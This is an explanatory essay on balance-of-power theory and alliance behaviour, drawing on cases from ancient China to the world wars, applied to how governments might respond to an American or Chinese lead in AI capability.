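# Balancing, Bandwagoning and Alliances When AI Power Shifts Quickly

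## What can a state do when another grows stronger?

In international relations, balancing and bandwagoning are opposite responses to a state whose power is growing. A government balances when it arms or finds allies against the stronger state, and bandwagons when it takes that state's side. Scholars developed the theory from the history of armies, fleets and industrial economies, drawing many of their examples from Europe before 1945 and from the Cold War. Many governments now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence (AI), because companies in the United States, followed by companies in China, build the most capable systems, and most other countries have no comparable developer.

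*Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) explains why it matters a good deal for strategy which response is more common. If states unite against whoever expands, conquest does not benefit the conqueror, and a great power can tolerate a loss in some distant region. If they join whoever is winning, one loss leads to the next, and the great power has to defend places of little value in themselves. Dean Acheson reasoned in the second way in 1947, when he warned the US cabinet that the fall of Greece would affect Turkey, Italy, France and all of Western Europe. Likewise, a state leading in AI has reason to look like the winner if it expects others to bandwagon, but reason to worry about frightening them if it expects them to balance.

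### From anarchy to the balance of power

The theory starts from anarchy. In this field the word has nothing to do with chaos: it means that no authority stands above states. A shopkeeper can call the police on a thief, but a government whose neighbour invades can only appeal to other governments, and nobody can make them come. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, derived the best-known account of the balance of power from that condition in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). The argument goes roughly like this:

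1. No authority protects states from one another, so each has to see to its own survival.
2. Survival ranks first among a state's aims, because only a state that is sure of surviving can safely pursue tranquillity, profit or power.
3. The stronger a state becomes, the more harm it can do to others, and nothing above it stands in the way.
4. Other states therefore build up their own strength or combine. Those that are free to choose go to the weaker side, since the stronger side is the one that threatens them and the weaker side values them more.
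5. States that neglect all this suffer for it, and other governments learn from their example.

Balances of power thus keep forming even if no government sets out to create one. Schweller quotes Waltz's phrase "Success leads to failure", which means that a state that gathers too much power provokes opposition.

Whether states oppose a stronger state or join it depends largely on whether they put survival first. Waltz accepted that states would join the stronger side if they wanted above all to maximise their power, but he thought states care more about keeping the position they have. Schweller argued that this is true only of satisfied states. A government that wants territory or status it does not yet have may take large risks to get it.

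The political scientists Christensen and Snyder (1990) pointed out a different limit in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*. Waltz set out to explain patterns across the whole system of states, such as the recurrence of war and of balances of power. His theory is less useful for predicting what one government will do next year, because a policy and its opposite can sometimes both follow from his premises. That is a serious gap for a question like whether Japan or France will try to match American AI, and other scholars have spent decades trying to fill it.

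### The choices

*Internal balancing* means responding to another state's power by building up one's own capabilities. After the United States used atomic bombs in 1945, the Soviet Union built its own bomb and tested it in 1949. Internal balancing is expensive, but it doesn't require a state to rely on other states' promises.

*External balancing* means answering another state's power by allying with others. France and Russia did this against Germany in the 1890s, and Britain came to terms with Russia in 1907. According to Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Germany's leaders had thought such alignments impossible, but their own actions brought them about. A state can gain allies faster than it can build a new industry, but those allies may not come to its aid. Walt gives the example of France, which went to war with Prussia in 1870 confident that Austria-Hungary would soon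 join in. Austria-Hungary stayed neutral, and a key part of the French strategy failed.

A state may also be tempted by *buck-passing*, which means leaving other states to do the balancing. When German troops marched into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead in opposing Germany. A buck-passer may want to save money and lives or, as Christensen and Snyder add, may hope to come out relatively stronger while the others weaken each other.

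*Chain-ganging* is the reverse error: a state follows an ally into war because the ally's defeat would leave it exposed. In 1914 Germany could not credibly threaten to stay out of a war that Austria-Hungary had started, because Austria-Hungary's break-up would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. Waltz held that both errors arise in a world of several great powers. When there are only two, neither depends on small allies for its survival, and neither can leave the balancing to a small ally, which would be too weak to do it. If the United States and China are the only two great powers in AI, this reasoning suggests that they should be fairly safe from both errors. Weaker countries are not, since each can still hope that another will pay for an alternative.

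*Underbalancing* means failing to respond, or responding too weakly, to a real threat. Schweller introduced the term in *Unanswered Threats* (2004) and expected it most from fragmented states whose leaders worry about domestic politics. His cases include interwar Britain and France. His later book, also titled *Unanswered Threats*, gives a stricter definition, quoted in E-International Relations' review. It requires that the state face a "dangerous and unappeasable aggressor" and that its own efforts be essential to deter or defeat that aggressor. Historians can check both conditions afterwards, but a cabinet usually can't while events are unfolding, which makes it hard to accuse any government today of underbalancing. A country that spends little on AI may be overlooking a threat, or it may have judged correctly that nothing it could afford would change the outcome.

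Many governments try to avoid choosing between rival powers. *Hedging* means keeping useful ties with both sides at once, so as not to depend on either. Malaysia is a standard example. *Explaining Hedging* (Kuik, 2024) describes the country as neutral between the United States and China at the highest level, but with much closer defence ties to the United States and diplomatic and development ties that have more strands with China. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) found that scholars agree only that hedging has to do with managing risk. Some use the term for a position halfway between balancing and bandwagoning, others for a mixture of economic engagement and military insurance. *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging* (Kuik, 2025) reports a growing consensus that "hedging" describes middle states' policy towards China better than "balancing" or "bandwagoning" does. Kuik is one of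 the concept's main theorists, so this report warrants some caution, but Malaysia's policy does fit badly under any other heading.

### One word for two kinds of behaviour

The two scholars who did most to shape the debate defined bandwagoning differently. Waltz used the word to mean joining the stronger coalition. Walt, who thought that states respond to threats rather than to power alone, redefined it as aligning with the source of danger. Bandwagoning in Walt's sense is a kind of submission, in which the weaker state makes lopsided concessions, accepts a subordinate role and tolerates its new patron's misdeeds. Walt surveyed alliances in the Middle East and then in Southwest Asia, and concluded that balancing is far more common than bandwagoning.

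Schweller thought Walt had settled his result in advance by defining bandwagoning as giving in to a threat. In ordinary English that is capitulation, whereas people climb on a bandwagon because it is winning and they want a share. Italy declared war on France in 1940 mainly to gain from a German victory, not to protect itself from Germany. Stalin's eagerness to fight Japan in 1945 likewise had more to do with spoils than with safety. Walt knew these cases and named the hope of spoils as one of two motives for bandwagoning, along with appeasement. But every state in his survey faced an external threat throughout the period, so the survey can't show how often unthreatened states join a winner for profit.

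Schweller seems to be right on this point, since Walt's finding is good evidence only about states under threat. But Schweller's claim that bandwagoning is far more widespread rests on historical examples, not on a survey comparable to Walt's, and some of the increase comes from his wider definition. The categories can also be hard to tell apart. Schweller asks whether the Soviet Union, in its 1939 pact with Nazi Germany, was bandwagoning to divert an attack or passing the buck to France and Britain, and suggests that the two may amount to the same thing.

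Below, bandwagoning has its broad meaning of siding with the stronger or more threatening state, whether from fear or for gain. The narrow sense would miss much of what matters in AI, because a government may side with the United States to get chips for its data centres without fearing it. But such rewards may not influence governments much. Walt tested whether superpower aid to the Middle East had this effect during the Cold War, and found that economic and military assistance by itself had relatively little effect on which side states took.

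### What has to hold for balancing to work

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Kenneth Waltz granted that a theory no longer applies if the conditions it assumes have changed. AI has not put any authority above states, so anarchy in his sense remains. But the argument also depends on three other conditions, which are seldom spelled out and may no longer hold.

Governments have to see a shift in power before they can respond to it. Battleships took years to build in open yards, and steel output appeared in published statistics. But knowing a rival's strength was not always enough to prompt a quick response. Walt attributed the democracies' slow response to Hitler to the ambiguity of his intentions before the Munich agreement of 1938, and noted that they responded vigorously after March 1939.

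States also need time to respond. Balancing can succeed only if other governments notice a rival's growing lead, and then arm or negotiate an alliance, before that lead becomes decisive, meaning that the leader can dictate terms. Secrecy delays detection and fast technical progress shortens the time available, so each makes the other a worse problem. Waiting can still be sensible when a government does not know what it is facing. *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, a study of responses to rising powers, treats the value of delay as one factor in whether states balance.

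Allies must also be able to combine their strength. Waltz argued that the weaker side is safer only if its coalition becomes strong enough to dissuade an attack. In industrial war, allies could more or less add their strength together. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia together had 27.9% of world industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary, according to Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988). After Russia dropped out and the United States joined, the coalition's share was 51.7%. Shells from one ally's factories could supply another ally's guns, and each additional army gave Germany another front to hold.

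### What AI power is made of

AI capability depends on chips, data centres, engineers and trained models, and each differs from conventional weapons in how states can acquire, share or lose it. Training and running a large model takes many thousands of specialised chips, whose combined output is known as compute. A government can buy and ship chips as it would artillery, but very few firms can design or make the best ones, so the states that host those firms can withhold them from almost everybody. Chips also fall behind within a few years, while a tank can serve for decades. Data centres, the buildings that house and power the chips, are fixed in place. Several allies can pay for one together, but only one of them will have it on its soil, and splitting the training of a single model between distant sites slows it down. Countries can hire engineers away from rivals and friends, and a democracy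 can hardly forbid them to leave. A trained model is a file of numbers, so its owner can give an ally a copy and keep the original, which is impossible with a destroyer. But a thief can copy the file too, and once a developer publishes an open-weight model, one that anyone may download and run, nobody can recall it. Many users never hold the file and instead reach the model over the internet, on machines that the developer owns or rents. This access is easy to sell and just as easy to cut off, so an ally that rents a model loses it when the provider closes the account, whereas it would keep a tank it had received even if the spare parts stopped coming.

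All three conditions therefore look less secure for AI than for fleets. A developer can use its best model in-house for months before releasing it, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever runs on its chips, so a foreign ministry might not know that a lead had opened. A chip factory takes years to build, and it is unclear whether an AI lead would take longer than that to become decisive, or would become decisive at all. Countries can get a better model by pooling money and chips before training, but ten mediocre models from ten countries do not add up to an excellent one. The chips may also come from the state that the group hopes to balance. France and Russia did not need German permission to mobilise in 1914, whereas a coalition that depends on its rival for chips may be unable to balance against it if the rival can stop the supply.

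## How often, and how fast, have states balanced in the past?

Waltz meant balance-of-power theory to apply wherever independent states compete. But most of the evidence came from modern Europe, whose history had suggested the theory, so that evidence was a poor guide to whether it holds elsewhere. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), by nine scholars led by William Wohlforth, found no general tendency towards balance in eight case studies of other systems of states, covering more than two thousand years.

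Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) explain the design at greater length in *The Balance of Power in World History*. They asked whether power usually stayed divided among two or more strong states or whether one state became a hegemon, meaning that it effectively controlled the foreign policy of the others. They also asked how the other states responded. They counted a government as balancing only if it acted to check the state that might come to dominate the whole system, and as bandwagoning if it allied with that state against a local rival. Their cases ended in hegemony "over and over again". That outcome alone would have refuted balance-of-power theory, so they also examined whether states had tried to balance and failed.

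States have sometimes balanced against a dominant power, but not always quickly, widely or successfully. In China's Warring States period, the kingdom of Qin faced several coalitions, broke them up with bribes and separate deals, and conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BCE. Assyria dominated the Middle East for over a century before the Babylonians and Medes sacked its capital in 612 BCE. Greek states balanced successfully against Persia in 480 and 479 BCE, but their victory monument lists only 31 of several hundred Greek communities, and some others, such as Thebes, fought on the Persian side.

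Several obstacles help to explain why coalitions came late or fell apart. States often pass the buck, because a coalition that stops a hegemon also protects the states that stayed out of it. The rising state can encourage this by offering some potential opponents a share of the gains. Governments are also often unsure which state is the real danger, and by opposing one they may help another to dominate later. A country that adopts Chinese AI models to escape dependence on American ones runs this risk. Internal balancing is difficult too, because reforms that strengthen a state usually require powerful people to give something up, and they resist.

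Nexon (2009) reached a similar conclusion in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, judging that four books on the subject together gave strong grounds for rejecting balance as the normal condition of international politics. Nexon also distinguished whether states balance from whether power ends up balanced, which helps reconcile this judgment with *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*. That study examines three ancient systems with three great powers each, two in China and one in the eastern Mediterranean, and finds that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. Their balancing did not prevent both Chinese systems from ending with one state ruling the others, in 280 and 589 CE.

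### Leading on land and leading at sea

Europe is the great exception, since no state has ever ruled the whole continent, and even Rome held only part of it. A 2005 article by Jack Levy and William Thompson on the European great powers from 1495 to 1999 found that coalitions against the strongest land power became much more likely once it held about a third or more of the great powers' combined military capabilities. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, summarized the result by saying that great powers systematically opposed land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe, but did not systematically oppose weaker leading land powers.

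Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that states formed coalitions against the leading power in the global maritime system much less often than against the leading power in Europe. The leading sea powers included the Netherlands, Britain and then the United States. Greater concentration of power at sea made these coalitions fewer and smaller, contrary to balance-of-power theory. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. The absence of a military coalition against the United States after 1991 is therefore less puzzling than many scholars had thought.

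Their explanation is that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. A large army next door can occupy a country's capital, whereas a large navy can ruin its trade but can't easily govern its people. Land threats may also explain part of the pattern, because states that feared Louis XIV or Napoleon needed British money and ships, whatever they thought of British naval power. But sea powers could still provoke opposition. During the American War of Independence, France, Spain and the Netherlands fought Britain, and Russia organised a league of neutral states to resist British searches of their ships.

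An AI leader that sells chips and access to models looks more like a sea power. It wants customers, its firms earn money abroad, and most of its customers do not expect it to invade. If the resemblance holds, a larger American lead would bring the United States more partners and fewer opponents. But foreign governments tolerated the Royal Navy partly because it could not reach far inland, and AI-assisted cyberattacks can. China has a large army and land borders with fourteen countries, so a Chinese lead in AI would add to the kind of land power that European states combined against.

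### Alliances and imitation

The historian Paul Schroeder doubted that balancing was the usual response even in Europe. He argued in *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994) that threatened governments often hid, for instance by declaring neutrality, or joined the stronger side. Some tried to "transcend" the conflict by agreeing on rules that would settle it. Much of his evidence comes from the wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France. Prussia stayed neutral from 1795 to 1806, and Spain, Russia, Austria and Prussia were all allied with France for part of the period. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia did not all fight France together until 1813, about twenty years after the first coalition formed.

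Schroeder's account and Levy and Thompson's statistics conflict less than they seem to. A count of coalitions correctly shows that Europe balanced against Napoleon, while a history of each government's policy shows how many of them tried other policies first. Schroeder's evidence is more useful for judging how fast states balance, and it is discouraging. Europe had time to make mistakes for twenty years because France never defeated Britain or held Russia.

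In another reply to Schroeder, *Balancing in Neorealism*, Parent and Rosato (2015) agree that great powers have typically avoided balancing through alliances over the past two centuries. But they argue that these powers have consistently balanced internally, by arming and by copying their rivals' military advances, and that Waltz's emphasis on self-reliance should lead us to expect this. Their argument fits well with what happened after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. Austria-Hungary introduced universal conscription in 1868, France in 1872 and Russia in 1874.

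This is probably the most useful finding for AI, though it covers only great powers, which by definition have the industry and population to copy a rival. It suggests that China will build its own frontier models (the most capable of their time) whatever alliances it makes. It is of little use for predicting what Brazil or Poland will do, since they may be unable to copy the leader however much they spend. It also doesn't establish how long copying takes, and individual cases are better evidence of that than averages.

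### The *Dreadnought*

HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship, carried ten twelve-inch guns where most earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Its keel was laid in October 1905 and it entered service in December 1906. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, describes its launch in 1906 as the start of a naval arms race in which every major power tried to imitate it, but the idea was less of a surprise than that suggests. An Italian designer, Vittorio Cuniberti, had proposed such a ship in print in 1903, and the US Congress authorised two battleships of the type in March 1905, before work on *Dreadnought* began.

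During 1905, Germany's naval leaders knew roughly what Britain was planning with *Dreadnought*, and that autumn Admiral Tirpitz, the head of the navy office, decided to build similar ships. German yards started no battleship between August 1905 and July 1907 while designers worked out a larger type. The first, *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, about four years after Tirpitz's decision and nearly three years after *Dreadnought*. The new ships were also too big for the canal that linked Germany's two coasts, which engineers did not finish widening until June 1914.

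Britain kept building in the interval, and by the time *Nassau* was ready the Royal Navy had seven all-big-gun ships: four battleships and three faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. It could have had more, but a Liberal government that wanted to save money ordered only two in its 1908 programme. In 1909, alarmed by reports that Germany was secretly speeding up construction, the government ordered eight. Admiral Fisher, who had pushed *Dreadnought* through, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong. The king thought this was mad, and Britain did not attack.

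Germany matched the design of Britain's dreadnought battleships but never built as many. When war began in August 1914, Britain had twenty in service and Germany had thirteen. The measured delay therefore depends on what one counts as catching up. The same is true of AI, since a country may train a model as good as the leader's and still lack the compute to run it on anything like the same scale. *Dreadnought* also disadvantaged Britain by making older battleships obsolete, because Britain had far more of those than anyone else.

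### The American atomic monopoly

The Soviet government learned of the atomic bomb long before the United States used one. Spies in Britain reported on the British project in autumn 1941, and Stalin approved a small research programme in September 1942. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb, a month before the Americans tested it. But Stalin waited until after Hiroshima to give the project full priority. On 20 August 1945 he set up a committee to run it, and Soviet scientists tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949.

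The Soviet bomb came four years after the crash programme began and seven years after the first decision. It was close to a copy of the American one, so espionage helped, but spies couldn't supply uranium or build reactors. The first Soviet reactor for producing plutonium in quantity started up only in June 1948. In July 1949 American intelligence analysts still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. They learned of their mistake in September, when an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris over the Pacific.

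The United States did less with its nuclear monopoly than one might have expected. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused terms that let the Americans keep their bombs until controls were in place. Some American officers and commentators talked of preventive war, but President Truman's government never adopted it as policy. The American stockpile was also small at first, with nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in mid-1948. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948, and the United States responded by flying in supplies.

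In both cases the rival needed about four years to go from a serious decision to a working equivalent. Two cases can't establish a rule, and both rivals were unusually capable. Each knew what to build well before it could build it, and the physical work, which involved shipyards, reactors and ore, was the slow part.

### When balancing worked

Geography and strength affected which states balanced. Kaufman and colleagues set out the usual expectation that neighbours of a rising power will resist sooner than distant states, because they are its most likely victims and can fight from defensive positions at home. Very weak states have more reason to hide or submit, since their contribution would hardly change the result. Germany and the Soviet Union were strong enough for their own efforts to matter, had governments willing to pay for them, and did not need an ally to produce the weapon.

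Europe also had help from Russia and later the United States, outside powers with resources that no state in the middle of the continent could match. Without them, the failures to balance before 1914 and in the 1930s would have done far more damage. An AI competition that already includes every large economy has no comparable outside power left to join it.

Balancing was also easier when the leading state could not readily use one gain to make the next. An empire that governed its conquests well could tax them and recruit from them for further conquests, which *The Balance of Power in World History* treats as a route to hegemony. By contrast, having battleships did not help Britain design better ones. It had to pay for each new ship out of taxes, while German yards were free to work at their own pace.

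The leading state's restraint also mattered. Britain left the German fleet alone while it was weak, and the United States let the Soviet programme continue. If either had attacked, its rival might never have had its four years to balance. Waltz's theory leaves out such decisions, and a government planning its response to an AI lead can't assume that the leading state will show the same restraint.

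## Why did balancing fail before the two world wars?

Germany threatened to dominate Europe twice in the first half of the twentieth century, and largely the same opponents made opposite mistakes in response. In 1914 five great powers went to war within a week, most of them in support of an ally. In the 1930s governments left it to one another to deal with Hitler until much of the continent had fallen. Christensen and Snyder wanted to explain this difference, which Waltz's theory leaves unexplained.

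Christensen and Snyder added one variable, taken from the political scientist Robert Jervis: whether leaders think attackers or defenders have the advantage in war. Leaders who think attackers have the advantage expect short wars, in which an ally may collapse within weeks. Late help would be useless, so they have to promise support in advance, with few conditions, and send everything at once, which leads to chain-ganging. Leaders who think defenders have the advantage expect an ally to hold out alone and even a victorious aggressor to end up exhausted. They can wait and save their own strength, which leads to buck-passing.

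Leaders' choices depended on whether they believed attack or defence had the advantage, and before both wars they were wrong. In 1914 firepower and trenches favoured the defender, but Europeans remembered the quick Prussian victories of 1866 and 1870, and general staffs with little civilian supervision preferred to attack. By the late 1930s tanks and aircraft had made attack much easier, but leaders still expected defence to have the advantage because they remembered the trenches.

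### The alliances of 1914

Germany's war plan did much to turn a Balkan quarrel into a European war. The elder Moltke, who led the general staff until 1888, thought Germany could hold off France from behind fortifications while making a limited attack on Russia. Alfred von Schlieffen, a later chief of staff, feared that France would overrun those defences, and planned to defeat France first. Any war with Russia would therefore begin with an invasion of France. The plan also left few German troops in the east, so Germany needed Austria-Hungary's army to keep Russia busy. In early July 1914, a week after a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne, Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia.

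Russia gave France only lukewarm support against Germany in the 1911 crisis over Morocco, and France afterwards tied itself more closely to Russia. French leaders came to fear abandonment (an ally failing to give expected support) more than entrapment in a Russian quarrel. When Austria-Hungary mobilised part of its army in November 1912, Russia reviewed its military stocks and concluded that it could not fight. The French war minister complained to the Russian military attaché about this weak response and told him that France was ready.

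Russia's behaviour is good evidence for the theory because it conflicts with the simpler idea that states balance when they expect to be attacked next. As late as 1910, Russian planners thought Germany would send its main force against them in a war over the Balkans, yet they resisted a tighter alliance with France. After about 1911 they expected Germany to attack France first, and they wanted the alliance more, fearing that France would fall quickly and leave them alone. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before it had finished mobilising. Germany moved two army corps from the western front to meet the invasion, which may have helped France slightly. German forces destroyed a Russian army of about 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

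Britain was protected by the Channel and a large navy, so it could be more cautious. It avoided committing itself until the last days of the crisis and then sent a small army, hoping France and Russia would do most of the fighting. It gave up this approach only in 1916, when France was close to exhaustion.

Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, argued that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that the First World War did not break out in this way. Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* (2011) that they had never tried to explain why war began, only why European wars spread across the continent. Tierney has a point about reluctant allies. Germany encouraged Austria-Hungary, the French were keener than the Russians on a firm response in 1912, and Italy stayed out in 1914 despite its alliance with Germany and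 Austria-Hungary. But the narrower claim about how the war spread still holds, because a dispute over Serbia required Germany to invade Belgium and France only if Germany believed it had to win in the west first.

### Passing the buck to 1940

Hitler conquered countries one at a time, and each conquest helped provide resources for the next. Czechoslovakia had thirty-four divisions and one of Europe's largest arms makers. By 1941, about 40% of Germany's steel came from outside its 1937 borders.

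France missed its best opportunity to fight Germany in September 1938. Germany would have needed most of its army to conquer Czechoslovakia, leaving eight divisions in the west, where its defensive line was unfinished and had 517 bunkers. Britain offered no help, and France did not fight. It went to war over Poland a year later, when Germany had thirty-five divisions available in the west and 11,283 bunkers. Christensen and Snyder attribute the reversal to a change in British policy. Britain had guaranteed Poland and started to enlarge its army, so the French expected a sizeable British force to join them within about six months. They thought the two countries could then wear Germany down from behind their defences, as in the previous war.

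Each ally also tried to make the other contribute more. French leaders left the route through Belgium open partly to draw Britain into defending it with them. The British war secretary, Leslie Hore-Belisha, argued that Britain should announce it would send no army to the continent, so that France would extend its fortifications to the sea. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, thought those fortifications were so strong that Hitler might not attack them.

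Stalin's policy is the hardest for rival explanations to account for. Like the tsar's government in 1914, he expected to fight Germany eventually, expected France to be attacked first, and would be stronger in two or three years. The tsar's army attacked early to help France, but Stalin made a pact with Hitler and waited for the western powers and Germany to exhaust each other. Horror of bloodshed can't explain Stalin's choice, and ideology explains little, since the tsar had allied with a republic. According to Nikita Khrushchev's memoirs, the fall of France in 1940 astonished Stalin. Still, he had killed or imprisoned many of his officers in 1937 and 1938, which gave him good reason to avoid war whatever he thought of French defences.

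### How many aircraft did Germany have?

The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany an air force, so Germany built one and kept it secret until March 1935. British leaders feared this force more than any other part of German rearmament and found it the hardest to judge.

*Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of Britain's official history of the war, compares the forecasts with what investigators found after Germany's defeat. In 1934 the Air Ministry learned of a plan to give Germany a first-line strength of 576 aircraft by October 1935, counting those in combat squadrons but not trainers or most reserves. At the end of 1934 the German squadrons held 146 aircraft. Germany had 565 aircraft of suitable types in total, but many lacked engines or other parts.

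In November 1934 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the House of Commons that the German air force was approaching equality with Britain's and would be nearly twice its size by 1937. Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister, answered that Germany had between 600 and 1,000 military aircraft and that Britain would still lead by almost 50% in Europe a year later. Baldwin was roughly right about Germany's current strength, but his forecast assumed that Germany would not speed up, and Germany adopted a larger programme two months later.

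In March 1935 Hitler told the British foreign secretary that the German air force was already as strong as the Royal Air Force (RAF). *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, from the RAF's official history, shows this was false. Counting reserves, Britain had at least 3,000 combat aircraft and Germany can't have had more than about 1,000. The Air Staff, the RAF's professional heads, insisted that Britain was still ahead, but the Cabinet preferred to believe Hitler. In May Baldwin told Parliament that his estimate of the future had been "completely wrong".

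Hitler's boast probably helped Britain by alarming ministers into speeding up rearmament. The Air Staff had proposed to build up to about 1,500 first-line aircraft at home by March 1939, and ministers brought the date forward to March 1937. But the plan provided few reserves, and the Air Ministry assumed that Germany would reach about 1,500 in 1937 and then spend two years consolidating. When war came in September 1939, Germany had 3,609 first-line aircraft and Britain had 1,911, including those overseas.

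By then the government had known for three years that it was losing the air arms race in numbers. *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect* (Pischedda, 2022) describes how British air intelligence changed its forecast in the autumn of 1936. Until then analysts had expected German expansion to peak in 1937 and Britain to catch up by 1939. Afterwards they expected Germany to keep growing fast. In October 1937 the Air Staff proposed to reach by the summer of 1941 roughly the strength that Germany was expected to have in late 1938.

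The British also badly misjudged what German bombers could do. In 1934 the RAF estimated that Germany could drop up to 150 tons of bombs a day on England if it held the Low Countries. By 1939 the estimate was 700 tons a day, with perhaps 3,500 on the first day. The heaviest raids on London, in April 1941, dropped about 1,000 tons in a night, and the Germans flew them from bases in occupied countries. In 1938 Germany had no such bases, its fighters could not have escorted bombers to Britain, and its air doctrine gave priority to supporting the army. Yet fear of bombing was one of Chamberlain's reasons for giving way at Munich. He then shifted spending from bombers to fighters, and by mid-1939 he thought a German air attack would probably fail.

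More alarm would not always have led to better policy. France ordered hundreds of aircraft in a panic between 1933 and 1935, and by 1938 its air force was full of planes unfit to fight the Germans. The RAF expanded more slowly, partly because it was waiting for better designs, including the Spitfire.

### Was Britain buying time?

Ripsman and Levy argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008) that British leaders understood the danger quite well. Ripsman and Levy define appeasement as a sustained policy of one-sided concessions that aims to avoid war, at least in the short term. A government may adopt it to settle grievances for good, to quiet a lesser enemy while it deals with a greater one, or to gain time to arm and find allies. They think Britain mainly wanted time. Its leaders believed that the balance of power had already tipped towards Germany by 1936 and that rearmament would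 tip it back by the end of the decade. On this reading, Britain was balancing internally all along, and the concessions to Hitler were meant to protect its rearmament.

The intention seems real, but Germany made better use of the time. On an index of military, industrial and demographic strength that Pischedda cites, Germany's share of all the great powers' capabilities rose from 14% in 1934 to 24% in 1939, while Britain's rose from 9.5% to 13%. Between October 1938 and September 1939, Germany's stock of military aircraft grew by 179% and Britain's by 91%. Pischedda's explanation is *competition neglect*: people ask how much stronger they will be later and forget that their rival will grow too. When the Cabinet discussed Czechoslovakia in March 1938, one minister, unnamed in the minutes, did ask whether Britain's relative position would improve, but most of his colleagues still supported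 Chamberlain's policy.

These figures leave out quality, which mattered a great deal. In the year after Munich, the RAF replaced most of its obsolete fighters with Hurricanes and Spitfires and extended its radar network, and in 1940 it used both to defeat the German air offensive. Britain's monthly aircraft production rose from 158 in April 1938 to nearly 800 by the outbreak of war, about the same as Germany's. Pischedda answers that German aircraft also improved, and that ministers seldom mentioned fighters or radar when they decided to wait. Both points can be true. The delay helped Britain defend itself against air attack, but it also gave Germany Czechoslovakia's weapons and factories and more time to prepare for the attack on France.

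Schweller's book explains underbalancing by four domestic conditions: whether leaders agree about the threat and the remedy, whether the leadership is united, whether society is united, and how easily the government could fall. The first two mostly affect whether a state is willing to balance, and the last two mostly affect whether it can raise the money and soldiers to do so. France fits this account well. It had a caretaker government when German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, and no government on the day Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. In Britain, concern for the budget and for normal trade held back aircraft production until March 1938.

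Domestic weakness doesn't explain the contrast with 1914 so well. Russia's regime was fragile after the 1905 revolution, yet it did too much for its ally. Stalin passed the buck even though he had no voters or coalition partners to worry about. Beliefs about attack and defence seem to better explain which error the great powers made, while domestic politics explains more about why the democracies armed so slowly.

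The beliefs were not always sincere. In 1938 General Maurice Gamelin, the French chief of staff, warned French politicians that attacking Germany's western defences would mean another Somme, but told Chamberlain that a joint offensive would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder acknowledge that the French often used defensive arguments to justify a policy they already wanted. They say much the same of Basil Liddell Hart, a British military writer who first opposed sending a large army to France and only later developed the argument that France could hold without one.

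### Which beliefs about AI would have the same effects?

The AI equivalent of believing that attack has the advantage would be believing that the first country to build a sufficiently capable system will soon be impossible to catch. People have reason to believe this if they expect AI to take over AI research, so that each model speeds up work on the next. They might also expect AI to break into other countries' networks faster than defenders can repair them. A government that believed the first country would pull ahead for good would want to commit to an ally early, because help that came after the race was decided would be worth little. It might put its chips, engineers and electricity into the ally's project with few conditions, and accept the risks the ally took with safety or its quarrels with a rival, much as France accepted Russia's quarrels in the Balkans.

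States would pass the buck if they thought an AI lead would be short-lived or of little use. If competitors can copy a frontier model within months, or if skilled workers and good data matter more than owning the best model, a country can safely let others spend the money. A government might even hope, as Stalin did, that its rivals would wear each other out, in this case by spending enormous sums on capabilities that latecomers could buy cheaply. Middle powers, which have significant economic or technical strength but no leading AI developer, are also subject to the usual temptation to let a neighbour pay for any joint alternative.

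Some people benefit from each of these beliefs. AI companies can raise more money if investors and officials think the winner will take everything, and a government that can't afford a frontier developer would rather believe it doesn't need one. That doesn't make either belief false, but a minister's stated view of AI may be a poor guide to the reasons for a policy, as Gamelin's two briefings were.

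Competition neglect probably carries over to AI most directly. A government that announces a large data centre due to open in three years may compare it with what the leader has today, even though the leader will keep building in the meantime. The French aircraft orders illustrate the opposite mistake. A country that rushes to buy chips may find them outdated before it has learned to use them well.

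The analogy with AI is weakest on geography. Christensen and Snyder had in mind a checkerboard, on which a state's neighbour is its likely enemy and the country on the neighbour's far side is its natural ally. That ally was valuable because it forced the enemy to divide its army. The leader in AI can keep all its engineers working on one model even when its rivals form an alliance. Hitler also gained the Czech arms factories at once by conquest, whereas a country that falls behind in AI loses engineers and customers to the leader gradually, if at all. Christensen and Snyder expected checkerboard reasoning to become less useful as sea and air power replaced armies.

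The theory also assumes several great powers, whereas AI may have only two, which by Waltz's reasoning could do without allies. Whether the United States could do so is uncertain, because American AI companies depend heavily on chip factories in Taiwan and on Dutch chipmaking machines. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, treats the Indo-Asia-Pacific as having several powers, applies the theory to American alliances there, and expects allies to have less room to hedge as the rivalry with China continues.

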